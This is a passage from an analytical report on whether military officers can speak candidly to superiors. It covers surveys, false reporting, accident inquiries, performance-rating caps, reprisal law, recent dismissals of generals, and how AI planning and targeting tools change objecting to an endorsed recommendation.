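Lieutenants and captains score 9 to 15 points below majors and colonels on every item. Part of the gap is probably real, since a colonel has more freedom than a lieutenant. But people who dislike the Army also tend to leave before they become colonels, and Riley and colleagues note that higher-ranking and longer-serving respondents had given more positive answers throughout the survey's history. A brigade commander who judges from personal experience that people can speak freely therefore relies on an unusually favourable sample.

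An Army task force had found a similar split in 2013. Junior officers did not believe that higher headquarters let them use disciplined initiative or take prudent risks as much as senior officers claimed. The task force thought the juniors might have had little experience of mission command, or might have served in units that didn't practise it.

These figures are now old. The Army scheduled another round of the survey for 24 October to 24 November 2022 (Moshier, *Center for Army Profession Annual Survey of Army Leadership*), but it does not appear to have published the results.

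Officers who leave the Army give a more negative account. Army Times' *The Army doesn't know why junior officers are leaving* (2023) describes a survey in which the most cited reason for leaving was a lack of autonomy or control. Respondents' comments on leadership repeatedly used words such as "toxic" and "yes-man". These results differed from those of the Army's own career survey, and a survey about leaving tends to attract people with grievances.

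The two-phase rule also makes the "yes-man" complaint hard to interpret. In the river-crossing example, suppose a battalion commander argues in private against using the bridge, loses, and then briefs the plan with conviction. The battalion's captains see only the briefing, so they can't tell whether the commander objected first, as doctrine requires, or never objected.

British evidence on this point is more limited. Successive editions of the Armed Forces Continuous Attitude Survey, the Ministry of Defence's annual survey of personnel, have found that most people who experience bullying, discrimination or harassment make no formal complaint, often because they expect nothing to happen or fear for their careers. These findings concern reporting mistreatment, and officers might find it easier or harder to question a plan.

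The British Army regards reluctance to speak as a problem. Its inspectorate devoted a 2022 report, *Evolving the Challenge Culture within the Army*, to the subject. *Ground View*, a May 2026 column in the Army's magazine, *Soldier*, presents the Challenge Triangle as a model for speaking up "confidently and proportionately". Taylor, the corporal who complained about the one-page guideline, wrote that Army culture often discourages initiative and that junior commanders may hold back suggestions for fear of seeming presumptuous. Neither the column nor Taylor's article estimates how many people hold back.

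### False reports and "Lying to Ourselves"

Researchers have learned more about false reporting than about silence. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the U.S. Army War College described how otherwise conscientious officers came to certify things that were untrue.

The process starts because many headquarters can impose a training course, an inspection or a form on a company, and none of them has to add up the total. A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. They could not do all of it, but they still had to report that they had.

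A commander who admitted missing a requirement would have to explain the failure, but one who falsely certified that it was met would hear no more about it. Superiors had usually signed similar forms themselves, so they had a fair idea how unreliable the reports were, but they passed them up anyway. The top headquarters then saw full compliance and had no reason to drop any requirement. Wong and Gerras argued that after enough repetition, officers stopped seeing the signature as a moral choice.

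Wong and Gerras talked with officers of various ranks about how they coped with these demands. Many began by insisting that they were honest, then described "checking the box" or giving headquarters what it wanted. Open discussion suits this subject, because a questionnaire that asked "Do you lie?" would have recorded only the claim of honesty. But Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample, so they cannot estimate what share of reports was false. They base their claim that false reporting was routine on how readily officers in different jobs recognised it.

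The 2015 survey supports the first step of their account. A quarter of active-duty leaders called stress from workload a serious problem, up from 18% in 2009. Among those who reported moderate or serious stress, 47% blamed a lack of time. Some commented that their leaders accepted new tasks when subordinates already had too many. These responses show that the pressure was still there, but they don't prove that anyone falsified a report.

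The study's implications for candor in planning are less clear. Paolozzi (2013), in *Closing the Candor Chasm*, makes a useful distinction between candor and merely telling the truth. In one of his examples, from February 2003, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops an occupation of Iraq would need. Shinseki first left the precise number to the commander in the region, which was truthful but not, in Paolozzi's terms, candid. Pressed for a range, he gave the candid answer of several hundred thousand, knowing that senior Pentagon officials wanted a small force.

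A company commander who signs a false training report fails even the lower standard of not lying. A logistics officer who says nothing about the fuel problem at a briefing has not lied, but has not been candid either. The first failing does not imply the second, because an officer could easily sign the false report and still speak up about the fuel. The superior who receives the false report often suspects the truth, and the report may concern something neither of them thinks important. The brigade commander, by contrast, may have no idea that the tanks will run out of fuel, and the logistics officer knows it matters.

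But false reports can damage planning even when everyone at the briefing is frank. If a battalion certifies that all its drivers can cross a river at night when some cannot, just to meet a deadline, the brigade's planners will count on those drivers. Nobody at the briefing will object to the plan, because nobody there knows the report is false.

### What happened to warnings before three disasters

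Unlike surveys, accident inquiries can trace a single warning from person to person. The U.S. Navy's November 2017 report on two fatal collisions that summer includes one case in which officers did speak up.

The destroyer *John S. McCain* was due to enter the crowded shipping lanes near Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017. Ships in such waters post a sea and anchor detail, a larger and more experienced team than the normal watch. The executive officer, the navigator and the senior watch officer all recommended posting it early, but the captain chose a later time, and the ship entered the lanes with its normal watch.

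Shortly before 5.30 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, and ordered the team on duty to divide the work between two sailors. They made mistakes in the transfer and thought they had lost the steering. The destroyer turned into the path of a tanker and collided with it, and ten sailors died. The Navy concluded that the collision would have been unlikely if the special team had been in place early enough.

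The three officers had followed the two-phase rule. More candor at the planning stage would probably have changed nothing, because the captain had already heard the recommendation from three people whose job was to make it, but had not given it enough weight.

Two months earlier, on 17 June, the destroyer *Fitzgerald* had collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. The officer in charge of the bridge did not call the captain as the other ship came close, although Navy procedure required it. This failure differed from silence at a briefing because the officer only had to report a fact, not challenge a decision the captain had made.

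On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to identify such hazards and show that they were under control.

BAE Systems, the contractor, prepared the safety case and presented it as finished in 2004, when about 40 percent of the hazards were still open and about 30 percent more were unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company did not tell its customer this. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not press the matter, and the Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the document without examining it properly. A review team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened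 the Nimrod's airworthiness, but the RAF and the ministry paid too little attention.

Some of the people involved worked for companies that wanted to complete a contract, so the case is only partly about military hierarchy. It is more useful as a warning about shared responsibility, because the contractor, the adviser and the project team could each assume that somebody else had checked. The same thing can happen in a brigade staff if the operations officer assumes that the engineer has inspected a bridge and the engineer assumes that the reconnaissance troops have.

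All three inquiries followed a disaster, so it is easy to see in hindsight which warning was right. Nobody holds an inquiry when a navigator urges caution unnecessarily or a captain rejects bad advice. These cases therefore show how warnings get lost but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Is mission command only praised?

Some officers think the problem goes beyond individual warnings. They argue that the Army praises mission command while its headquarters practise detailed control, telling subordinates how to do their work.

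Ryan Orsini, an Army officer, makes this case in *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*, which he wrote for The Strategy Bridge soon after the 2019 manual came out. He draws on the scholar Eitan Shamir to describe two gaps. An army that adopts mission command from another country first interprets it to suit itself, and then its habits and circumstances pull its practice away from its own doctrine. Orsini adds a third gap, in trust. Soldiers who keep hearing about initiative while receiving detailed instructions stop believing that the institution means it.

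His examples are mostly about technology and money. In Iraq and Afghanistan, units were widely dispersed, but headquarters had enough information to supervise them closely. When budgets tightened in the 1990s and 2010s, the Army relied on centralised decisions and training schedules.

General Stephen Townsend has acknowledged that many Army leaders found mission command both confusing and insincere, according to a 2020 monograph by Major Ryan Alexander for the U.S. Army's School of Advanced Military Studies. Alexander blamed some of the confusion on constant rewriting of the manuals. By his count, the Army had rewritten one of them five times since 2003.

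The 2015 survey does not fit this criticism easily. Between 71% and 78% of active-duty leaders rated their immediate superior effective at each of six mission command behaviours, and about three-quarters were satisfied with their freedom at work. But Riley and colleagues warn that people rate their own superior more kindly than leaders in general. Someone may trust a battalion commander and still think that the Army as a whole micromanages. Leaders also received little feedback on mission command, as only a third of respondents said that performance counselling covered how well they practised it.

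Close control is sometimes right, as Orsini, one of the critics, accepts. Breaking through a modern defence may require several commands to act together at a single opening, and a unit that seizes an opportunity by itself can win locally while damaging the larger campaign. A tightly controlled river crossing is also consistent with the 2019 manual. Orsini objects to adding control merely because the technology allows it.

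A lieutenant who reports having little freedom may have a nervous commander or may be taking part in an operation that needs exact timing, and neither the survey nor the complaints can show which.

Tight control doesn't excuse a commander from listening, but it may make soldiers less likely to speak candidly if they have concluded that the Army's official invitations to do so are insincere.

### Fear, futility and agreement

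Suppose the brigade commander asks for objections to the bridge and nobody speaks. The staff may be afraid to object, may think objecting is useless, or may agree that the bridge is the better choice. The commander hears the same silence in each case but should respond differently to each.

Officers write most often about fear as the reason for staying silent. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that leaders must be able to give candid advice without fearing retaliation. Taylor's junior commanders have a milder fear, of seeming presumptuous. Whether objecting actually harms an officer's career depends on the officer's reports and on promotion boards.

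An officer who expects to be ignored may stay silent without being afraid. In the 2015 survey, some respondents complained that leaders did not ask for feedback on workload or did not use what they received. Fewer said that people felt discouraged from speaking up about it. These written comments were about workload, so they are weak evidence of how officers behave during planning, but they suggest that the expectation of being ignored deserves at least as much attention as fear.

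The two causes often come from the same behaviour. *Sixteen Things I Wish I Could Tell My Senior Rater* (2023), an opinion piece in *From the Green Notebook*, complains of leaders who hold a session to gather feedback and then talk for as long as the people they invited. It adds that many subordinates conclude from such reactions that a request for candor is really a request for good news. A captain who watches the boss argue with every comment may decide that making another would be risky or pointless.

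A great deal of silence must come from agreement, which gets less attention because it is a less interesting explanation. Most plans that reach a decision briefing are probably adequate, and the staff has already spent hours improving them. A commander who assumes that silence always means fear will waste time looking for objections that don't exist.

Asking the staff to write down their preferred crossing, unsigned, before the commander names one can help separate the causes of silence. If nearly everyone writes "bridge", the later silence probably means agreement. If half write "ford" and then say nothing at the briefing, something is stopping them. Frightened officers should write freely, because anonymity removes most of the risk in objecting. Officers who think the commander never listens may still not bother to give reasons, and a promise of protection will do little to change that.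 They would need to see an objection change a plan, or at least hear why it did not.

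## Do promotion systems punish candor?

A promotion system can punish candor without anyone intending it, because the superior an officer contradicts often writes that officer's performance report. Nobody knows how often this happens. Studies of American officers have measured intelligence, personality and opinions about promotion, but none has measured candor.

### Who writes the report?

An officer's rating chain is the group of superiors who write and review the officer's performance report. In the U.S. Army, the rater is normally the immediate supervisor and judges how well the officer did the job. The senior rater, usually the rater's own boss, judges the officer's potential for higher rank. The Army's *Evaluation Reporting System* (2025, para. 1-4b) requires rating chains to follow the chain of command or supervision as closely as practicable.

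This makes sense, since those superiors see the officer's work. But in the river-crossing example, the brigade commander is probably the logistics officer's senior rater. If the officer argues for the ford at the decision briefing, they are telling the person who will judge their potential that the favoured plan is wrong, and doing so in front of the staff.

Paragraph 1-4b also requires rating officials to assess their subordinates candidly. The forms have no entry for whether a subordinate was candid with the rating official. A rater can praise the fuel warning under "intellect" or leave it out, depending on whether they valued or resented it.

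American law protects some people whose duties may require them to displease a commander. Article 37 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice forbids superiors to consider an officer's work as a court-martial member when writing a performance report, or to give a defence lawyer a lower rating for representing a client zealously. Staff officers who argue for a course of action the commander dislikes have no equivalent protection.

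### The cap on top ratings

Under paragraph 3-9, the senior rater places each captain in one of four boxes: Most Qualified, Highly Qualified, Qualified or Not Qualified. Fewer than half of a senior rater's reports on captains may be Most Qualified, and the Army intends that box to identify the top third. The February 2025 revision removed diversity policies and replaced the word "gender" with "sex", but listed no change to the cap. *Army Fitness Test (AFT) Entry Guidance on Evaluation Reports* (2026) shows that the Army was still using the same series of forms in May 2026.

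Suppose a new brigade commander has ten captains to rate, including the logistics officer. Fewer than half can get the top rating, so the commander can give only four. If the commander ranks the logistics officer fourth, the officer gets the top box. If the argument about the ford loses the officer a little goodwill and the officer slips to fifth, the rating drops to Highly Qualified, the box for the majority. This can happen without anger or dishonesty on the commander's part, because when two captains are very close, the memory of an awkward briefing may be enough to decide between them.

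An experienced senior rater has more room because the cap applies to a running total. A commander who has already rated 40 captains and put 13 of them in the top box could put all ten new captains there too and still be at 23 out of 50. The Army advises senior raters to keep this kind of cushion. New senior raters have less room, since only one of their first four reports at each rank may carry the top rating. A strong captain can therefore miss the top box because the report was among the senior rater's first. If a top rating exceeds the limit, Army headquarters labels the report Highly Qualified but still counts it against the senior rater as a top rating.

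So a Highly Qualified rating may result from an argument, bad timing or competition from four better captains, and the officer who receives it usually can't tell which.

Raters work under a similar limit. When the Army introduced these forms, the U.S. Department of Defense reported that raters could give their own top mark, "excels", to fewer than half of the officers at each rank. For colonels, the senior rater's top two boxes are "Multi-Star Potential" and "Promote to BG" (brigadier general). A senior rater must use the two combined on less than 50 percent of their reports on colonels, and "Multi-Star Potential" on less than 24 percent.

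### How boards read reports

Promotion boards decide from files, so they know an officer's candor only through what superiors wrote. Each evaluation report has a label reflecting the senior rater's record of ratings. It also shows how many officers of the officer's rank the senior rater currently rates, so the board can take into account when a rating comes from a very small group.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 19 promotion-board members and 31 active-duty officers for *Military Officer Performance* (2024). The board members said that performance reports gave them enough information to choose whom to promote. Some of the officers disagreed, saying that misused or overused phrases could hide where someone needed to improve. The interviews were too few to represent the services as a whole.

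Dayton Daily News' *Military services need more training, better feedback on officer evaluations* quotes a board member who found reports less useful because they gave "the best possible image" of the officer. If most reports are glowing, a senior rater can harm an officer with merely polite praise. The phrase "a capable officer who will do well at the next rank" contains no criticism that the logistics officer could appeal, but board members used to superlatives may read it as a warning.

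Officers understand how much such wording matters. In June 2024, the Army Board for Correction of Military Records (2024) considered an officer's request to change one rating from Highly Qualified to Most Qualified. The officer also wanted the senior rater's comments to describe him or her as first of six staff officers and in the top 5 percent.

One middling report seldom ends a career, because boards read a series of them. Reports from important jobs, such as command of a company, count for more, and an officer may have only two or three of those. Competition is tougher at higher ranks. According to Reader Supported News' *Hegseth Strikes Female and Black Navy Officers From Promotion List*, boards review hundreds of files over as long as two weeks and choose only about 5 percent of those eligible for a first star. At that rate, a slightly cool phrase from one senior rater could matter a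 great deal.

### British reports

British officers face the same conflict of interest. An officer's immediate superior normally writes the annual appraisal as first reporting officer, and a more senior officer adds a second opinion. Under the Ministry of Defence's guide to challenge, superiors should never sideline someone who disagreed with them, but they can still write that person's appraisal.

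Nicola Reid, a British artillery captain, pointed out another weakness in *Followership through Change*, published by the Centre for Army Leadership. She wrote that the Army's reporting system concentrates on leadership behaviours, and she recommended assessing followership too, at least in mid-year appraisals. Those appraisals are a good place to start, because a superior can tell the logistics officer that the fuel warning was useful, or badly timed, while there is still time to act on the advice.

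Adding followership to the annual report would be riskier. A fair superior would credit subordinates for arguing well and then supporting the decision, but a less fair one could use the new heading to mark them down for arguing.

### What have researchers measured?

*Intellectual Capital* (Spain, Mohundro and Banks, 2015) reports an analysis of 13 years of West Point graduates from Everett Spain's doctoral thesis. The analysis compared graduates' college admission test scores, a stand-in for cognitive ability, with their later selection for early promotion and battalion command.

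Officers whose scores were one standard deviation higher had lower odds of all three outcomes.

| Outcome | Reduction in odds for each standard deviation of cognitive ability |
| --- | --- |
| Early promotion to major | 29% |
| Early promotion to lieutenant colonel | 18% |
| Selection for battalion command | 32% |

The 29 percent reduction is in the odds of early promotion to major, not in percentage points. If 10 percent of one group were promoted early, about 7 percent of an otherwise similar group scoring one standard deviation higher would be.

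Spain and colleagues controlled for gender, ethnicity, graduation year, branch, months deployed, physical performance and several other factors. To check whether the brighter officers were simply less motivated, they grouped officers by their military grades as cadets, which came largely from 11 ratings of their performance in cadet jobs. They found the same pattern in the low, middle and high groups. The boards had no direct information about anyone's cognitive ability.

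The analysis also controlled for academic performance at West Point, which makes the result harder to interpret. It compared officers who had earned similar grades despite different test scores, and those with higher scores may have worked less hard. That habit could explain their slower promotion. Grouping by military grades deals with part of this problem, but a cadet can work hard at drill and put little effort into mathematics. The sample also excludes officers who did not attend West Point.

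Spain and colleagues offered four explanations. Intelligent officers may spend more time at graduate school and so collect fewer reports from operational jobs. Some senior raters may be biased against intellect, perhaps because they see a junior officer's questions as disloyalty. Intelligent officers may sense that the Army does not value ideas and lose motivation. Or they may be worse junior officers. Only the second explanation involves punishing candor, and the study can't separate it from the other three. The more intelligent officers may also not be the ones who speak up.

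*Changing Minds in the Army* (2013), by Stephen Gerras and Leonard Wong, who also wrote the study of false reporting, looked at personality. According to Spain and colleagues, students at the Army War College scored lower than the general American population on openness, the trait of being curious and receptive to new ideas, and those selected to command brigades scored lower still. Spain and colleagues do not give the size of either gap.

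This finding is more relevant to the people who hear objections than to those who make them, because an officer can be closed to new ideas and still be extremely blunt. If brigade commanders tend to be less receptive than their peers, the logistics officer will find it harder to persuade them. It is unclear whether boards prefer less open officers, or whether more open officers leave the Army or choose careers that do not lead to brigade command.

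The economist Tim Kane surveyed 250 West Point graduates and described the results in *The Atlantic* in 2011. Of those surveyed, 93 percent believed that at least half of the best officers left before serving a full career, and only 30 percent agreed that the military did a good job of promoting the right officers to general. These are opinions, many from people who had left, and "the best officers" may mean those the respondents admired. Respondents could have blamed slow promotion, family life or bureaucracy as easily as intolerance of dissent.

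A direct test would compare the later performance reports of officers who had objected to a plan with those of similar officers who had not, but armies rarely record who objected. Written records of objections, like those in the old German war diaries, would make the study possible, though officers might object less if they knew their objections were being counted.

### Officers who spoke up and rose

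Some famously candid officers did very well. In October 1917 General John Pershing, who commanded the American forces in France, criticised a division commander in front of the commander's own officers. George Marshall, then a junior member of the division's staff, took Pershing by the arm and angrily told him he was being unfair. Marshall's colleagues thought his career was over, but Pershing began asking for his opinion and later made him his aide.

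H. R. McMaster's career is harder to interpret. As a major, he published a book arguing that the Joint Chiefs had failed to give President Johnson candid advice about Vietnam. He later commanded a regiment in Iraq with notable success, but two boards passed him over for brigadier general before a third, led by General David Petraeus, selected him. Nobody outside the boards knows why the first two rejected him, and McMaster's supporters may have been too quick to blame his outspokenness. His eventual selection does suggest that a board's membership affects whom it promotes.

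Such stories can't show how often candor helps a career, because historians write about the people who became generals. For each Marshall, less generous commanders may have sent home several candid captains, or none.

Commanders have a good reason to reward useful advice, since they answer for the result. If the tanks run out of fuel at noon, a sensible brigade commander will remember who predicted it. But a warning that leads to a better plan may earn the officer who gave it less credit, because the disaster never happens and nobody can be sure it would have. An officer who was right may also be an uncomfortable reminder of the commander's mistake.

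Some officers who blame their candor for a poor performance report gave poor advice. An officer who objects to everything, gets the figures wrong and keeps arguing after the decision deserves a lower rating than one who objects once and is right. Reid warned that some British soldiers were using "the banner of challenge" to dispute parts of the job they merely disliked. She gave no figures, but some soldiers very likely do this.

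The rater is then judging a disagreement that he or she was part of. A commander who dislikes being contradicted will tend to remember the objection as badly argued, while the officer who raised it will tend to remember it as brave, and both may be sincere.

### Can an officer get a bad report corrected?

American officers can ask for an inquiry into a report and can appeal to have it changed, but they must prove it wrong. The Army presumes that a report in an officer's file is accurate, and paragraph 4-11 of its regulation requires clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption. In another case before the Army Board for Correction of Military Records, an officer alleged that a rater's comments were fabricated in retaliation, after the officer disagreed with the senior rater and asked to move to another staff section. The officer argued that no counselling or documents supported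 the comments.

An officer can more easily disprove a false statement in an evaluation report than prove that a lukewarm rating is unfair. A logistics officer wrongly accused of losing three fuel trucks can show that the unit still has them. But if the officer contests a rating of Highly Qualified, the senior rater can reply that four other captains were better.

Reprisal law covers fewer disagreements than many officers might assume. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act, in section 1034 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, forbids superiors to punish a service member for a protected communication, including by means of a bad report. What an officer tells the chain of command is protected if the officer reasonably believes that it is evidence of one of the following:

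- a violation of law or regulation;
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

An argument that the ford is better than the bridge fits none of these categories. The plan is lawful, and choosing speed over fuel is a judgment reasonable commanders make. An engineer who warns that the bridge will collapse has a somewhat better claim under the last category, though that category seems a poor fit for risks a commander knowingly accepts in battle.

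The law protects lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general much more broadly, whatever their subject. The logistics officer therefore has stronger legal protection for complaining about the plan to an inspector general than for raising the same concern with the commander, who can change the plan. The stronger protection covers nearly the opposite of what officers are supposed to do under the doctrine on candor.

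Even when the law applies, investigators have to decide whether the superior would have given the same rating anyway. The superior can easily cite the cap on top ratings as the reason for it.

### Asking people other than the boss

If the problem is that one or two superiors control the report, an obvious remedy is to ask other people as well. The U.S. Army tried this with multi-source feedback, in which subordinates, peers and superiors assessed a leader, and with a version for commanders called Commander 360. It had ended both the feedback requirements and Commander 360 by the time it issued *Evaluation Reporting System* (2019).

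A brigade commander could learn from this kind of feedback that the staff was afraid to object. It did little to help the logistics officer, because the same person still wrote the officer's report. It also had a drawback, since leaders who depend on subordinates' approval may avoid giving unpopular orders.

The Army then began using subordinates' views in selection. The Command Assessment Program, which began in 2020 with candidates for battalion command, brought officers to Fort Knox, Kentucky, for several days of physical, written and cognitive tests and a meeting with a psychologist. Assessors also had ratings from the candidates' peers and subordinates. A panel interviewed each candidate from behind a screen so that its members would not recognise a friend. In January 2025 the departing Army secretary, Christine Wormuth, made the programme permanent, though her successors can undo that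 decision.

The programme addressed candor by giving weight to information from sources other than the officer's superiors. It could also screen out candidates who bullied their staffs, which would help the next logistics officer. But candidates needed good reports before they were invited to Fort Knox, so an officer who had missed the top box as a captain because of an argument might never have got there.

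A newer test, the Joint Warfighting Evaluation, applies to officers seeking their first star. The Pentagon's personnel chief, Anthony Tata, created it in a memo of 28 May to assess officers' analysis, communication and decision-making, Task & Purpose reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it publicly in September 2026. Colonels and Navy captains will have to work through a military problem and make decisions under pressure, according to *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026).

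A resentful senior rater can hurt an officer with faint praise in a written evaluation but has less influence over a test score. Whether this test rewards candor will depend on the problem that officers face. If they make a decision alone, assessors will learn how well they decide, but not whether they would contradict a superior. To test that, the Pentagon would have to include a superior who is wrong in the exercise.

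### Complaints and mistakes since 2025

Hegseth has also changed how service members complain. In a speech at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2025, he announced an overhaul of the inspector general system and promised to end anonymous complaints. He argued that poor performers were using complaints as a weapon against good leaders.

The Army has since rewritten its separate rules on harassment and discrimination. Soldiers will have less time to file complaints, and commanders will have more power to dismiss them, according to Task & Purpose's *Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints*. Complainants must identify themselves to equal-opportunity officials, who will keep their names confidential in most cases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army scraps anonymous harassment complaints after Hegseth protests weaponization*.

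These rules may affect candor indirectly, although they do not govern arguments about plans, where an officer who objects at a briefing was never anonymous. An officer whose commander retaliates will find it harder to complain anonymously. If the rules reduce malicious complaints, however, commanders may be more relaxed about criticism. Nobody has measured either effect.

Hegseth said in the same speech that honest mistakes should not define a career, and ordered changes to how long adverse information stays in personnel files. This could help someone who took a reasonable risk that failed, but not the captain who slipped from fourth to fifth, because a Highly Qualified rating is not adverse information.

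### The dismissals of senior officers

By early September 2026, at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders had lost or left their jobs under Hegseth, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. The Pentagon has often given no public reason, so outsiders have had to infer the reasons from unnamed officials' accounts and the timing.

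*All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026) lists many of the cases. On 2 April 2026 Hegseth asked General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, to retire immediately, more than a year before his term was due to end. ABC News' *Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George* (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement that thanked George but did not explain the decision. *Pete Hegseth Fires Randy George, Who Clashed With Him* (Rhodes) reports that military officials told reporters the two men had clashed over Hegseth's opposition to promoting Black and female officers.

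In late October Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia lost his post as the top planner on the Joint Staff. A Pentagon official accused him of giving classified information to the press and said he had failed three polygraph tests (Slayton and Nieberg, 2026, *Top military planner on Joint Chiefs of Staff latest general*). His predecessor, Lieutenant General Joe McGee, had retired a year earlier after reported disputes with Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine.

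The table separates public reasons from other explanations.

| Officer | Departure | Public reason | Explanation from the press or unnamed officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen. Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Fired, February 2025 | None | Hegseth had earlier suggested firing him for promoting diversity policies. |
| Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | Fired, August 2025 | None | Officials cited a loss of confidence. His agency's early assessment of American strikes on Iran had contradicted President Trump's account. |
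| Lt. Gen. Joe McGee, Joint Staff planner | Retired, autumn 2025 | Retirement | He had disputes with Hegseth and Caine. |
| Gen. Randy George, Army chief of staff | Removed, April 2026 | None | He clashed with Hegseth over promotions. |
| Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia, Joint Staff planner | Removed, October 2026 | None | An official alleged that he had leaked classified information. |

Kruse's case comes closest to punishment for unwelcome advice, because the assessment was his agency's professional judgment and it angered the White House, but the link is inferred from the order of events. McGee's case may be similar, though a dispute can be about conduct as well as advice. If George lost his job for defending officers on a promotion list, he was being candid about personnel, not about a military plan. The allegation against Sylvia, if true, has nothing to do with candor, since leaking to reporters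 is not advising a superior.

Hegseth has also intervened in promotions. Earlier in 2026 he struck four colonels, two women and two Black men, from the Army's nominations for brigadier general. Reader Supported News reports that the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, objected and insisted that all four had exemplary service records. Driscoll resigned on 31 August. The episode shows that a political appointee can override both an officer's reports and the board that read them, but it involved no known disagreement between the colonels and their superiors.

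A president is entitled to senior advisers he trusts, and the most senior officers have always served at his pleasure. Captains still get their evaluations from their own battalions and brigades, but the dismissals could affect their superiors. A colonel who hopes to become a general does not know the real reason for any of the dismissals, and may decide that silence is safer even if most had nothing to do with the advice officers gave.

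Competition for promotion is also getting harder. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth confirmed that the roughly 800 posts for generals and admirals will be cut by 20 percent, or about 160, by 1 January 2027. ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) quotes him as calling the cut "accountability and long overdue", while some members of Congress called it a purge. Whatever the purpose of the cut, a colonel competing for fewer posts has more to lose from one senior rater's displeasure.

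## What changes when the recommendation comes from an AI tool?

Contradicting an AI tool should be safer for an officer than contradicting the superior who writes their performance reports, unless the commander has endorsed the tool. If the commander tells the staff to trust the tool or its recommendation before they have finished their advice, an officer who then objects is disagreeing with the commander as well as the software.

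AI decision-support tools are software that summarises information, drafts plans or recommends courses of action to a headquarters. Many now use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### What are headquarters using now?

Targeting is the clearest wartime example. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, combines data from many sensors, then picks out and ranks likely targets. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that processing satellite images for a strike recommendation once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute.

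The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the command generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets this way in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. O'Connor (2026) gives similar totals in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but describes the first 1,000 targets as struck rather than listed. Neither account gives the number of the tool's targets that officers questioned or rejected, which would reveal the most about candor.

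The campaign's speed is also poor evidence that the recommendations were good. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the system reduced harm to civilians.

The Pentagon is nevertheless adopting AI quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the newest models within 30 days of release. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the department raised the number of companies whose models may run on its most secret networks from one to eight. Ordinary staff work has changed much less. Canter (2026) observed in *Automating the Action Officer* that typical Pentagon staff officers still do essentially the same work as their predecessors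 did in 1956.

Accounts of AI in planning, as opposed to targeting, come mainly from exercises. Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division described one at Fort Polk, Louisiana, for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for twenty minutes while software transcribed the talk. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, but its officers developed the courses of action by hand. They also had to correct the drafts, which contained wrong unit designations, invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes.

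In a two-week exercise at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College, an AI tool stood in for a corps headquarters while the 61 students played the staff of a division. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes how one medical service officer with limited targeting experience used the tool to send the students enemy updates, damage reports and guidance. Summaries averaged 20 pages, though they had rarely exceeded three in earlier years.

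The 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany went further and used ChatGPT to imitate its own commander, Colonel Donald Neal. Major Mike Eads, then the regiment's executive officer, built the persona and named it D6.1 after Neal's call sign, Dragoon 6. *My Commander Is Available 24/7* (Eads, 2025) describes the project. Eads spent about eight hours answering questions that ChatGPT generated about Neal, then added Neal's written guidance and the results of a personality test. In a command post exercise, D6.1 produced a mission statement, planning guidance and the criteria for comparing courses of action, so the staff did not have to wait for Neal.

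### How is contradicting an endorsed tool different?

Suppose the brigade commander opens planning for the river crossing by saying that the tool has been right all month and recommends the bridge. The logistics officer, worried about fuel, prefers the ford.

The difficulty starts before the officer speaks. A colleague would need hours to work up the bridge plan, and in that time the engineer could ask whether the bridge will bear a tank. The tool delivers a finished plan in minutes, with an answer to that question already built in. The engineer must now challenge a complete plan instead of raising a routine query during mission analysis, and the logistics officer has no alternative plan to compare with it. The tool's plan may not mention the ford at all. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the U.S. National Defense University, argues more generally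 that AI systems increasingly determine which data count and how options reach commanders. The Fort Polk brigade avoided this problem because its officers devised each plan before the tool wrote it down.

When the officer does speak, the commander's endorsement matters more than anything about the software. The tool has no rank or feelings, so if nobody had endorsed it, a captain could call its plan nonsense without offending anyone, which is not true of a major's plan. When two officers disagree about the crossing, the commander can judge between them. Here the commander has already sided with the tool, so an officer who advises something different is dissenting from a settled view. If the bridge plan is bad, the commander was wrong to trust the tool, and the whole staff heard the endorsement.

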